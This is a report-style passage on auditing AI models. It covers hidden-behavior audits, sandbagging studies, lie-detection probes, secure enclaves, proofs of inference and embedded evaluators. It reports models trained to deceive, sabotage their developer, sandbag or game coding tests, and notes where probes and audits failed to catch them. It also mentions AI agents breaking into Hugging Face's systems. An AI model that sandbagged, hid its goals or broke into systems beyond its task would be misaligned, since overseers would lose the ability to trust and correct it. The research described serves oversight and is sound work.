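AuditBench found less benefit from white-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests. An AI agent questioned each model, then made ten guesses at its hidden behavior and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat. Adding a second AI model that wrote varied text fragments for the target to continue raised the rate to 58.0%, more than any white-box tool did. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on the models trained most strongly against confessing.

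The agent was partly responsible for that failure. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that only passed the tests. An interpretability tool detected signs of competitive programming inside the model, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, was small even by the standards of its time, and a stronger investigator might use the same evidence better.

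The winning method also needs more than ordinary chat access, because it feeds the model raw text without the usual markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. A developer could give auditors this access without showing them the model's activations.

### Faults that a model conceals

Testing behavior can work very well when a model doesn't try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. One human auditor reviewed the agent's reports and most suspicious transcripts and identified all five models within two hours. The agent's summary and average scores would have exposed only one saboteur. Catching the other two required more time or skill in reading the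 agent's output, rather than deeper access to the models.

Auditing is far harder when a model conceals what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of three or four people audited five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. The team first spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and probes, and classified one model correctly. It was then allowed to fine-tune the models, and after another 80 person-hours it had classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than guessing would get on average.

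Fine-tuning was nevertheless the team's most useful tool. Training on one correct test answer was enough to bring a sandbagging model up to its full ability. But fine-tuning sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in the score didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

### Reading text or reading activations

Direct comparisons of black-box and white-box lie detectors have given conflicting results, and Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) call the record "mixed" in *Telling FIBS*. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim compared black-box monitors with and without help from probes. Goyal and colleagues summarize the result as a weak advantage for white-box detection, while *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) stresses that the probes also responded to features that only happened to accompany deception.

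Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, ran a more demanding comparison. They trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief and deny it. One model, which believed its user was a woman, used feminine endings when translating a sentence into French, then denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Cooney and colleagues scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly judged honest. Random guessing scores 0.5.

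Two activation probes had scored 0.85 and 0.81 on lies induced by a prompt, but they fell to 0.52 and 0.65 on models trained to lie. A classifier based on word probabilities fell from 0.85 to 0.50. An AI judge that read the model's written reasoning, but not its internals, scored 0.82. The judge had an advantage, though, because the researchers had kept only lies where the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief.

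*How to train your model organism* (2026) supports the idea that black-box audits depend on what a model writes down. In models with planted biases, it found a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model mentioned its bias in its reasoning and how often a black-box audit succeeded.

The weaker probe in the study by Cooney and colleagues also shows why a good AUROC can mislead. Its AUROC on the trained liars was 0.75, yet its balanced accuracy was close to chance. It tended to score lies higher than honest replies, but the researchers had set its threshold for flagging replies using ordinary text, and that threshold didn't suit the new models. An auditor has to choose a threshold before knowing which replies are lies, and the AUROC figures from Goyal and colleagues don't account for this difficulty.

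The best case for giving auditors access to activations comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues. They compared two models that gave the same denial of the same hidden goal. One model had the goal and was lying, and the other was telling the truth. Without the written reasoning, the two transcripts had the same structure, so a reader could not tell from the text which model was lying. A probe that read the activations caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. It was trained on more than 160,000 transcripts with many kinds of falsehood, which may explain why it detected unfamiliar lies better than the detectors that Goyal and colleagues trained on one kind.

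### Which audits need deep access

An auditor who wants to know how a model affects people mainly needs to query it many times. This applies to measuring hiring gaps and to most counts of harmful answers, although word probabilities can help estimate how often rare harmful answers occur with fewer queries. For these audits, a company that lifts its query limits but refuses to share activations provides most of the access that matters, while one that opens the model's internals but allows only a few hundred queries does not.

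Deep access matters most when auditors can't tell an honest answer from a dishonest one by reading the model's output. A false denial can match a true one word for word, and a falsified verdict looks like any other. More queries may then only produce more of the same text. The model's written reasoning can sometimes substitute for deep access, but only while models put their real reasons into it. Auditors should be able to fine-tune the model to find hidden abilities, and they should ask for training data as well as activations to find hidden objectives.

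Activations are of limited use to auditors without suitable data to train their detectors. Auditors need examples of many kinds of deception, preferably from the model under audit, and few outsiders could make a closed model produce them without its developer's help. A rule that guaranteed access only to hidden layers could leave auditors with detectors that recognise the kinds of deception in their training data but miss the deception that matters in the audit.

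## Giving deep access without handing over the model

An auditor can study a model's activations, fine-tune it or search its training data without holding a copy of the model or the data. Developers have good reason to prefer this, because they can revoke access but can't recall a copied file. In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete model ended up on BitTorrent, where anyone could download it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the case as an example of accidental exposure.

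Giving auditors a copy of the model causes problems for them too. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for studying data without seeing it, lists these problems in *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a case study on the UK government's website. The auditor needs enough computing power and engineering time to run the copy, and the company may change the version its customers use during the audit. The alternatives are research APIs, supervised rooms, remote execution and secure enclaves, which let the auditor study the model without receiving a copy.

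### Research APIs and supervised rooms

A research API works like an ordinary one but returns more. Suppose the researcher who suspects a hiring model of bias sends the API 1,000 pairs of CVs and asks for the activations at one layer. The developer's server runs the model and returns those activations with the verdicts, and the researcher can then train a probe on the activations on their own computer. For fine-tuning, the researcher uploads training examples and the server trains a separate copy of the model. The researcher can query that copy but never receives its weights.

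The developer, on the other hand, can see every CV and every training example. It can often work out from these what the researcher suspects, and the test questions may end up in the next model's training data, even by accident. The developer also decides what the API can do. OpenMined's case study warns that when an audit needs something the API doesn't offer, the company can refuse to add it because of the cost.

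In a supervised room, the researcher uses a computer on the developer's premises that can reach the model but can't send anything out. The developer can safely show much more this way, perhaps even the weights, because the researcher leaves with only results the developer has cleared. But few people can use the room, and the company sets their hours and rules. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* adds that researchers who visit such facilities take on significant legal liability, and that others can't easily repeat their studies.

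### Sending the code instead of the researcher

With remote execution, the researcher writes an analysis, the owner runs it on its own machines, and only the approved result comes back. OpenMined's software for this, PySyft, had its first trials on social media platforms. They were part of the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments and companies that formed after a gunman attacked two mosques in New Zealand in 2019. The coalition wanted outsiders to be able to study how platforms recommend content. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, follow one query at Dailymotion, a French video site:

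1. Dailymotion loaded a table onto a secure server. The table linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the site's algorithm had recommended it.
2. The company gave the researchers mock data to help them write their code. Mock data has the same structure as the real table but invented contents.
3. The researchers submitted a question, their code and an explanation of the method. They wanted to know whether the algorithm favored sexually suggestive videos.
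4. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and allowed the code to run.
5. The researchers received their answer, which was that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

The researchers never saw the real table, while Dailymotion saw their question and their method. Dailymotion could also have stopped the study at the fourth step. Beers and Toner point out that the owner could refuse any research question in every deployment up to then. A platform with something to hide could have refused this one, and the public might never have heard of it. Dailymotion was willing to have this question answered, so the reassuring answer is not evidence about questions it might have refused.

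LinkedIn provided about 70 million rows, each recording the top post in a user's feed during one session. According to OpenDP, a project that makes privacy software, LinkedIn also required differential privacy. This method adds random noise to each answer, which makes it hard to tell whether a particular person is in the data. A number called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection. Adding or removing one person can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1.

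For a simple count in which each person appears once, the usual method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, or 10 in this case. That makes no difference to a count of two million job adverts but ruins a count of 15 people, so the protection hinders auditors most when they are looking for harm to a small minority. LinkedIn also set a privacy budget for each query, which limits how much the answers can reveal in total. Without that limit, a researcher could repeat a question many times and average the noise away.

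Four outside researchers used the system at the two companies. OpenMined reports that the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of its recommendations, and that LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly. The findings about what the algorithms did are useful, but the researchers got them from logs and didn't look inside a model.

PySyft can also give evaluators access to training data. *Third party evals*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a search of more than 200,000 private documents for three fairly harmless biological agents, which stood in for dangerous ones. EleutherAI inspected the results before releasing them, and the evaluator received only a summary. The search for "influenza" found 57% of the relevant documents, and only 21% of its hits were correct. The team could calculate these figures because it already knew which documents were relevant.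 An auditor of a real company's data wouldn't know, and couldn't read the documents to find out what the search had missed. EleutherAI recommends that evaluators measure how well their method works before they use it on hidden data. It also says that evaluators need a way to verify that their code ran on the data the owner promised.

The same workflow could give auditors access to a model's internals. Researchers could submit code that trains and tests a lie detector on the activations, and the company would release only the detector's score instead of millions of activations. EleutherAI lists gradients and weights among the things future projects could study this way.

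### Secure enclaves

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because if a developer sees them, its next model may learn the answers in training. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of the 31 models it examined. An evaluator can download an open-weight model and test it in private, without showing its maker the questions. With a closed model, the evaluator normally sends the questions to the developer in plain text. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements do not adequately protect evaluators' secrets.

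A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The chip's manufacturer builds in secret numbers, which the chip uses to sign messages that anyone can check against the manufacturer's certificates. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It also signs a hash of the enclave's software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.

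To run a test, the developer and the evaluator first agree on the software and start the enclave. Each checks the signed fingerprint to make sure the software hasn't been swapped. The developer then uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its questions, both through encrypted connections. PySyft runs the test code only after both sides have approved it, then sends the results to the agreed recipients. Each side can also hide parts of its code from the other, but the hidden parts may use only agreed functions that can't send data out of the enclave, such as adding two arrays of numbers.

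OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tried this in 2024 with a secure enclave. They used GPT-2, which anyone can download, in place of a secret model, and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of secret test data. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes with everyone on one call. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds of that. The enclave didn't hide the model's architecture from the evaluator, and a company would probably want it hidden for a real product.

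In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with real secrets on both sides. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used prompts that no model had ever processed, about dangers such as cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate set of prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

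That guarantee still depended partly on trusting Google. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't work together against them, and in this pilot the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that Google's own services signed and verified the proof of what was running. They also found it too hard to rebuild Gemini's software entirely from open-source parts, so AVERI accepted some code it couldn't inspect. Google would have had to tamper with its own security system to read the questions, which is much better protection than a promise not to look. But the 2024 trial was cleaner in one respect, because it ran on Microsoft's cloud and neither side controlled the machine.

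The pilot also gave AVERI only black-box access, though with better secrecy, since AVERI just sent prompts and got answers. An enclave could run code that reads the model's activations, but both sides would have to approve that code. The developer could therefore still veto it, and whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off.

Model size is another obstacle. The pilot used one Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips. The 2024 trial team warned that in large clusters, the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model. In March 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed an agreement with OpenMined to research confidential evaluations (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026).

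### What the answers give away

A model's outputs can reveal information about it even when its weights stay on a secure server. A competitor can train a new model on its answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models. Hurel and colleagues also cite research in which outsiders recovered some of a commercial model's parameters from its outputs, and other work that extracted pieces of training data.

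Richer outputs generally give away more. Word probabilities, for example, save auditors many queries, and they are useful to copiers for the same reason.

Distillation is a weak reason to refuse an auditor a larger quota of ordinary queries. Anyone who wants to copy a public model can already buy its answers, and an audit of a few hundred thousand queries adds little to what customers can collect. Distillation is a stronger reason to withhold what customers can't buy, such as hidden reasoning or a version without safeguards.

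Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, with Google's support. They consulted 39 experts and rated how much each kind of access adds to each risk. Some of their ratings are below.

| Access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding its abilities from know-how | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
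|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Medium | Low | Not rated | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Not rated | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | Not rated | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Medium | Low | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that changing a model's internals, including by fine-tuning, is the riskiest kind of access overall. Their ratings are expert judgments, which they call indicative. The ratings also barely account for how the developer sets up the access. If an auditor fine-tunes a separate copy that the developer later deletes, the changes never reach customers. The taskforce itself recommends "sandboxed" fine-tuning, which is done in an isolated environment.

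Other recommendations include logging evaluators' sessions and reviewing their queries for signs of copying. These measures conflict with double-blind testing, since a developer can't review questions that it isn't allowed to see. To get around this, both sides could approve code that limits how much text or how many numbers can leave the enclave.

The taskforce also wants developers and evaluators to adopt shared terms for access, and suggests the levels AL1 to AL3. But it defines them differently from the original. *Expanding External Access* includes the model's written reasoning in AL1, whereas Hurel and colleagues put raw reasoning in AL2. A contract for "AL1 access" could therefore leave an evaluator without evidence it expected.

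### Evaluators as targets

Every evaluator with special access is another target for thieves. METR said in February 2026 that, as a precaution, it gives each unreleased model a codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers working on that model see its outputs. It had two security incidents in the next three months.

METR (2026) reports that in March, a researcher with no access to sensitive models was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the server's AI-written software silently turned off the login check. An attacker stole a key to publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so the theft didn't show up on a bill. Staff were also used to heavy traffic and strange error messages from METR's own large tests.

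In May, attackers searched METR's public systems for weaknesses, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left a way into a database of unpublished test results, which also contained some output from sensitive models by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. METR found no sign that the attackers had noticed the flaw, and believes that nobody took sensitive information in either incident.

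Neither incident involved weights, and METR doesn't list weights among the sensitive material it handles. It does hold keys to unreleased models and to models without safeguards, as well as some confidential information about how companies build them. A developer can cancel a stolen key but can't undo the theft of a trade secret. That is a good reason to use remote execution and enclaves, which leave less on the evaluator's computers to steal.

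METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones and added alerts for unusual spending. Hurel and colleagues recommend similar measures for evaluators in general, including physical security keys, access that expires automatically and a security assessment before an evaluator gets any access. These are sensible precautions against what happened to METR. But a three-person university group can't hire a head of security, so a strict assessment could exclude some researchers with the fewest ties to the industry.

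### Do companies still have grounds to refuse?

Beers and Toner conclude that companies can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for turning researchers away. OpenMined went further in an earlier case study, calling these "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight of AI systems. OpenMined based this claim on four researchers' queries at two social media companies, and it makes the software they used.

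For usage logs, the claim is mostly right. If an AI company says it can't let outsiders count what its chatbot tells people without exposing its users, it should have to explain why LinkedIn could do something similar. The objection is still fair for very small groups, where differential privacy adds too much noise.

The claim goes well beyond the evidence when applied to the internals of the largest models. The only double-blind tests of a proprietary model used a small model on a single chip and did not examine its internals. A developer can truthfully say that nobody has shown how to run a white-box audit of a trillion-weight model in an enclave. It would find it harder to justify refusing to admit a few vetted researchers to a supervised room, since that needs no new cryptography.

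Computing overhead is now a weaker reason to refuse deep access. Trask and colleagues report that their system adds less than 5%, and say the main bottleneck is the human work of legal agreements and code review. Companies can easily put off that work when nobody requires it. Beers and Toner accept that many companies may not want to cooperate, and call for laws requiring them to allow important research. One template they cite is a proposed US law that would make social media companies share internal information with researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted.

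## Checking that the model tested is the model in use

Even a thorough audit of a closed model doesn't show that customers get the model the auditor tested. With an open-weight model, the auditor can record which version they tested by publishing a hash of the model file, which acts as its fingerprint. Nobody knows how to make a different file with the same hash, so anyone with a copy can confirm, even ten years later, that it contains the same weights.

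Users of a closed model have no file to check. *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026) compares this with proprietary operating systems, whose makers now normally provide a hash for each component. AI companies publish safety assessments of their models, but outsiders cannot confirm that the system they are using is the one the company assessed.

### Models that change or disappear

Hosted models changed a lot in 2023, when many researchers were starting to rely on them. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether various numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less willing to follow an instruction to reason step by step. The model may not have lost any ability, but a paper that reported the March score for "GPT-4" soon described a version that customers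 no longer got by default.

In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, its programming model. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) pointed out that about a hundred academic papers had used it. After complaints, OpenAI let researchers apply to keep using Codex.

Developers sometimes submit a version of a model for testing that they never release. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation came second on LMArena, a site where people vote on anonymous models' answers. The version Meta released for download came 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena could make this comparison because the released version's weights were public.

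A service's behavior can also change while the weights stay the same. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that three bugs in its serving software had made some of Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks.

Developers have since made some promises about stability. OpenAI and Anthropic offer dated versions, so researchers can request the same one twice, though they have to trust that the weights behind the label haven't changed. Both companies also announce retirements in advance. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. But it did not promise outsiders access to them, and said only that it was exploring ways to keep some retired models available.

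### Comparing answers with a reference model

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money without telling anyone. It could switch to a smaller model at busy times, store the weights at lower precision, skip some of the model's layers, drop the start of a long conversation or reuse an old answer to a similar question. If it does this for only a few requests, the answers alone won't reveal it.

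Statistical tests can catch larger changes. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared commercial services with the original weights of four Llama models. They sent the same prompts to both and measured how similar the answers were as strings of text. If both sets come from the same model, two answers from different sets should be about as similar as two from the same set. If they are less similar by more than chance would explain, the service is probably running something different.

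With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected a deliberately altered model 77% of the time. Of the 31 services tested in the summer of 2024, 11 gave answers that differed from those of the original weights. A bug or openly reduced precision could also cause such a difference, so the result doesn't show that 11 companies were cheating.

This test requires the original weights. Without them, an auditor of a closed model can only compare the service's answers during the audit with its answers six months later. If the answers differ, the auditor knows that something changed but not what. If they don't, that is only weak evidence that other customers still get the audited model, because a developer that recognizes the auditor's account could keep serving the old model to that account.

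A service can make checking easier by recording fingerprints of the model's activations as it generates text. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this that works across different chips. Someone else with the same model then repeats the calculation, using a fraction of the original computation, and compares fingerprints. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. But as Song points out, the person checking needs the weights and the full text that went into the model. Customers of a closed service have neither, though an inspector working inside the company might have both.

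### Proving which weights produced an answer

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presented FlashProve, a prototype that produces such proofs for a model's answers. Anthropic built it with researchers at the universities EPFL and MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token.

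The developer starts by publishing a commitment to the weights. Like a hash, a commitment is a fingerprint that fixes the data, but it also lets the developer prove facts about the data later. Many systems build one from a Merkle tree. The developer splits the data into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one remains. To prove what a block contains, the developer reveals the block and one hash from each level of the tree. For a billion blocks, that is only 30 hashes. A system that has to keep the weights secret also adds random masking so that these checks reveal nothing useful. According to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to make a commitment, which covers about 16 million requests.

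The service then runs the model and produces a proof that the committed weights gave this output for this prompt. Making the proof much easier to check than the original calculation is difficult. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, which consists of long sums of products. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for open-weight models, checks these sums with a method called sumcheck.

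Sumcheck takes 20 rounds to check a sum of about a million terms. In each round, the prover sends a short polynomial that must match its previous claim. The polynomial's value at a random point then becomes the claim that the next round tests. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so a prover who starts with a false total will almost certainly end with a false value, which the checker catches by comparing it with the committed data.

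The chance that a false claim passes the check is at most nd/F, where n is the number of rounds, d is the highest degree of the polynomials and F is the number of possible random values. With 20 rounds, degree 2 and Sable's 2¹²⁴ possible values, the chance is at most 40/2¹²⁴, or about one in 5 × 10³⁵.

The random numbers come from hashing the proof so far, so the prover can't choose convenient ones and the auditor doesn't need to be online. The auditor downloads the commitment and the proof, but never receives the weights, and runs a checking program. For FlashProve, Pogorelec reports that this takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads, or 21 seconds with one thread.

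Suppose the researcher with the CVs tests a closed hiring model in March and gets a proof with every verdict. In September, a rejected applicant gets a verdict from an employer's software, also with a proof. If both proofs match the same commitment, the same weights produced both verdicts. Each proof also ties the verdict to the CV submitted, so the developer can't return the verdict on a different one. Goyal and colleagues tried to detect this kind of cheating from activations. The summary of *AViD Workshop 2026*, run by the research organization FAR.AI, singles out proving which version is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Such proofs would also help a developer notice if an insider had tampered with its model.

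### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof shows only which answers came from the weights that the auditor tested, not whether the committed model is safe. A model with a backdoor or a bias against some applicants produces proofs that are just as valid as a harmless model's, so the evidence about safety has to come from the audit.

Solberg also warns that users should never accept the commitment from the server they are checking, because a dishonest server could supply one for a different model. Anyone can compute Sable's commitment from an open model's published weights, but a closed developer has to publish its own, and auditors need to include it in their reports so that customers can compare.

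Weights are also only part of a product, since the company may add hidden instructions to the user's prompt or run a separate filter on the answers. Sable requires the person checking to see the entire input, including any hidden instructions, but few closed developers would agree to that. And customers can't use a proof for one answer to check answers that came without proofs. Anthropic suggests that regulators could use proofs to check that a company's chips are serving approved models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. Regulators would then need some way to account for all the chips, including those for which the company offers no proofs.

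FlashProve currently proves less than a customer might expect. Solberg, who works on a competing system, notes that by default a proof checks only the most likely next token after a given stretch of text. An optional setting checks every token of an answer, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check the random choice of tokens that most chatbots use, and if a service cuts an answer short, the proof is still valid for the shorter version. Sable covers the whole answer, including the random choices and the rule for when to stop. But it doesn't hide the weights, and about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal the entire model.

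The model that these systems prove also differs from the one that companies normally run. AI chips use floating-point numbers and round them as they go, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A different chip or mix of requests can therefore change a token and everything after it. A proof needs one exact answer, so both systems replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers.

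These versions are close to the originals but don't match them exactly. Solberg reports that Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original on the most likely token 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's version of Maverick disagrees with the original 6.8% of the time on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. If mismatches were independent and occurred 6.8% of the time, only about 3% of 50-token answers would match all the way through. The true share is probably higher, because a model's own answers tend to be more predictable than the encyclopedia text used in the test. Still, an honest company that served the ordinary model often couldn't prove its exact answers. It would have to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser check.

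People also have to trust the software that makes and checks the proofs. The FlashProve team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that its protocol is secure. The Lean proofs also cover a slow version of the checking program. But Pogorelec notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the code people run all match.

### The cost of a proof

The computing time needed for proofs has dropped sharply. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than running the model. FlashProve takes about 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running Maverick normally. The only earlier proof of Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin, while FlashProve takes about nine seconds when it handles many requests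 together.

The figures below come from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) and *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Solberg and Razzaq, 2026). They aren't directly comparable because the chips, models and text lengths differ. The figures for Attestable come from its maker's blog.

| System | Model | Chip | Tokens proved per second | Size of a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | A100 | 2.6 | Under 0.2 MB |
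| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 44 | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | H100 | 53 | 5 to 8 MB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | H100 | 111 | 19 MB for up to 1,024 tokens |

FlashProve reaches its speed by proving 24 requests at once, which takes nearly four minutes. Razzaq reports a speed of 17 tokens per second for a single request. FlashProve also can't handle more than 1,024 tokens per request, which is too short for a long conversation or for an agent working through a codebase. Longer texts take more time per token to prove, because the work of comparing every token with earlier ones grows with the square of the text's length. Sable takes 253 seconds to prove four texts of 4,096 tokens, but 398 seconds to prove one text of 16,384. Proving a single 4,096-token request with Sable costs about 6 cents.

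If proofs took as much computing as FlashProve's, proving every answer would take 70 to 95 times as many chips as producing the answers. But an auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample. Suppose a company answers a million requests and has to prove 1,000 of them, chosen after it has signed and sent the answers. That would add 7% to 9% to its computing bill. If it had secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of requests, the sample would have about a one in 23,000 chance of missing all of them. If it had done so for only 0.1%, that chance would be 37%. Random checks are therefore much more likely to catch a company that cuts costs on a large scale than one that targets a few people.

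Another method is to check a random sample of the calculations behind one answer. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) used this method to cut the time to make a proof from minutes to milliseconds, though the proof gives less certainty. That suits audits, where a company that cheats repeatedly will probably get caught.

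Song, an independent researcher whose project is separate from Anthropic's despite its name, uses sampling so that the company can run its ordinary model instead of a whole-number version. The proof checks random pieces of the work, allowing for rounding errors. If half of the work is fake, each check has a one in two chance of missing it, so 105 checks all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Catching a company that fakes only a tenth of the work with the same certainty takes 691 checks, and the proof then needs 6.6 times the resources. At the default setting, a company could skip just under half of the work on every answer and still pass. Song chose this setting because common ways of cutting costs, such as switching to a smaller model, affect nearly all of the work. The system is at an early stage, and proving an answer from a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on a GPU.

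### Audits that reveal neither data nor model

Developers could also use zero-knowledge proofs to support their own test results. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues combine proofs of a model's outputs on a dataset into a certificate of its score. Readers could then confirm that a private model achieved its published accuracy or fairness score, though they would still have to judge whether the test was good.

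*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended this to training data. In its system, ZKAudit, the developer commits to the dataset and the weights, and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. An auditor can then ask a question about the data, such as whether it contains a particular copyrighted image. The developer runs the search privately and returns the answer with a proof. This would solve a problem that EleutherAI found with remote searches, where the evaluator couldn't tell whether the code had run on the promised data. But ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture, and the researchers tested it on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are far smaller than a modern language model.

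Proving every step of training takes much more computation than proving an answer. Xia and colleagues cite a system that takes two to four minutes to prove one step of fine-tuning a small part of a language model, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids most of this work by proving only how well the finished model performs on inputs that the auditor chooses. Xia and colleagues list a time of 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and one input of 512 tokens, but this was a speed test with made-up numbers as inputs. This kind of certificate also doesn't show what was in the training data, so it can't replace the search that ZKAudit allows.

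All of these methods protect the developer's secrets better than the auditor's, because the developer has to run the auditor's questions through the model to produce the proof. Keeping the questions secret as well would take something like a secure enclave.

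## Evaluators working inside AI companies

A proof can tie an answer to a set of weights, but it can't show how the company trained the model or what its staff do with it before release. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began letting outsiders into their offices to find out. These embedded evaluators work for other organizations but have access to some of the company's internal models, records and staff. They have learned things that downloading open weights would not reveal. But each company kept the right to redact information from the evaluators' public reports.

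### What the companies promised

Until recently, outside testers often got a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that access shortly before release is too late, because a model can do serious harm inside the company long before the public sees it. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

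Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar proposal in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Amodei wanted every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside some banks as a precedent, and said Anthropic would start without waiting for its competitors.

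Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise on September 12. Both companies also made a weaker promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That wording doesn't mention employee-like access, and a company could arguably satisfy it by having an outside firm test a finished model.

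OpenAI announced its own program in November. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. He thinks the program plausibly meets the Accord but clearly falls short of what Altman promised.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI had let investigators in once, before any of these promises. In July 2026, AI agents that it was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Apart from any reporting the law required, OpenAI invited outsiders to study the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in detail.

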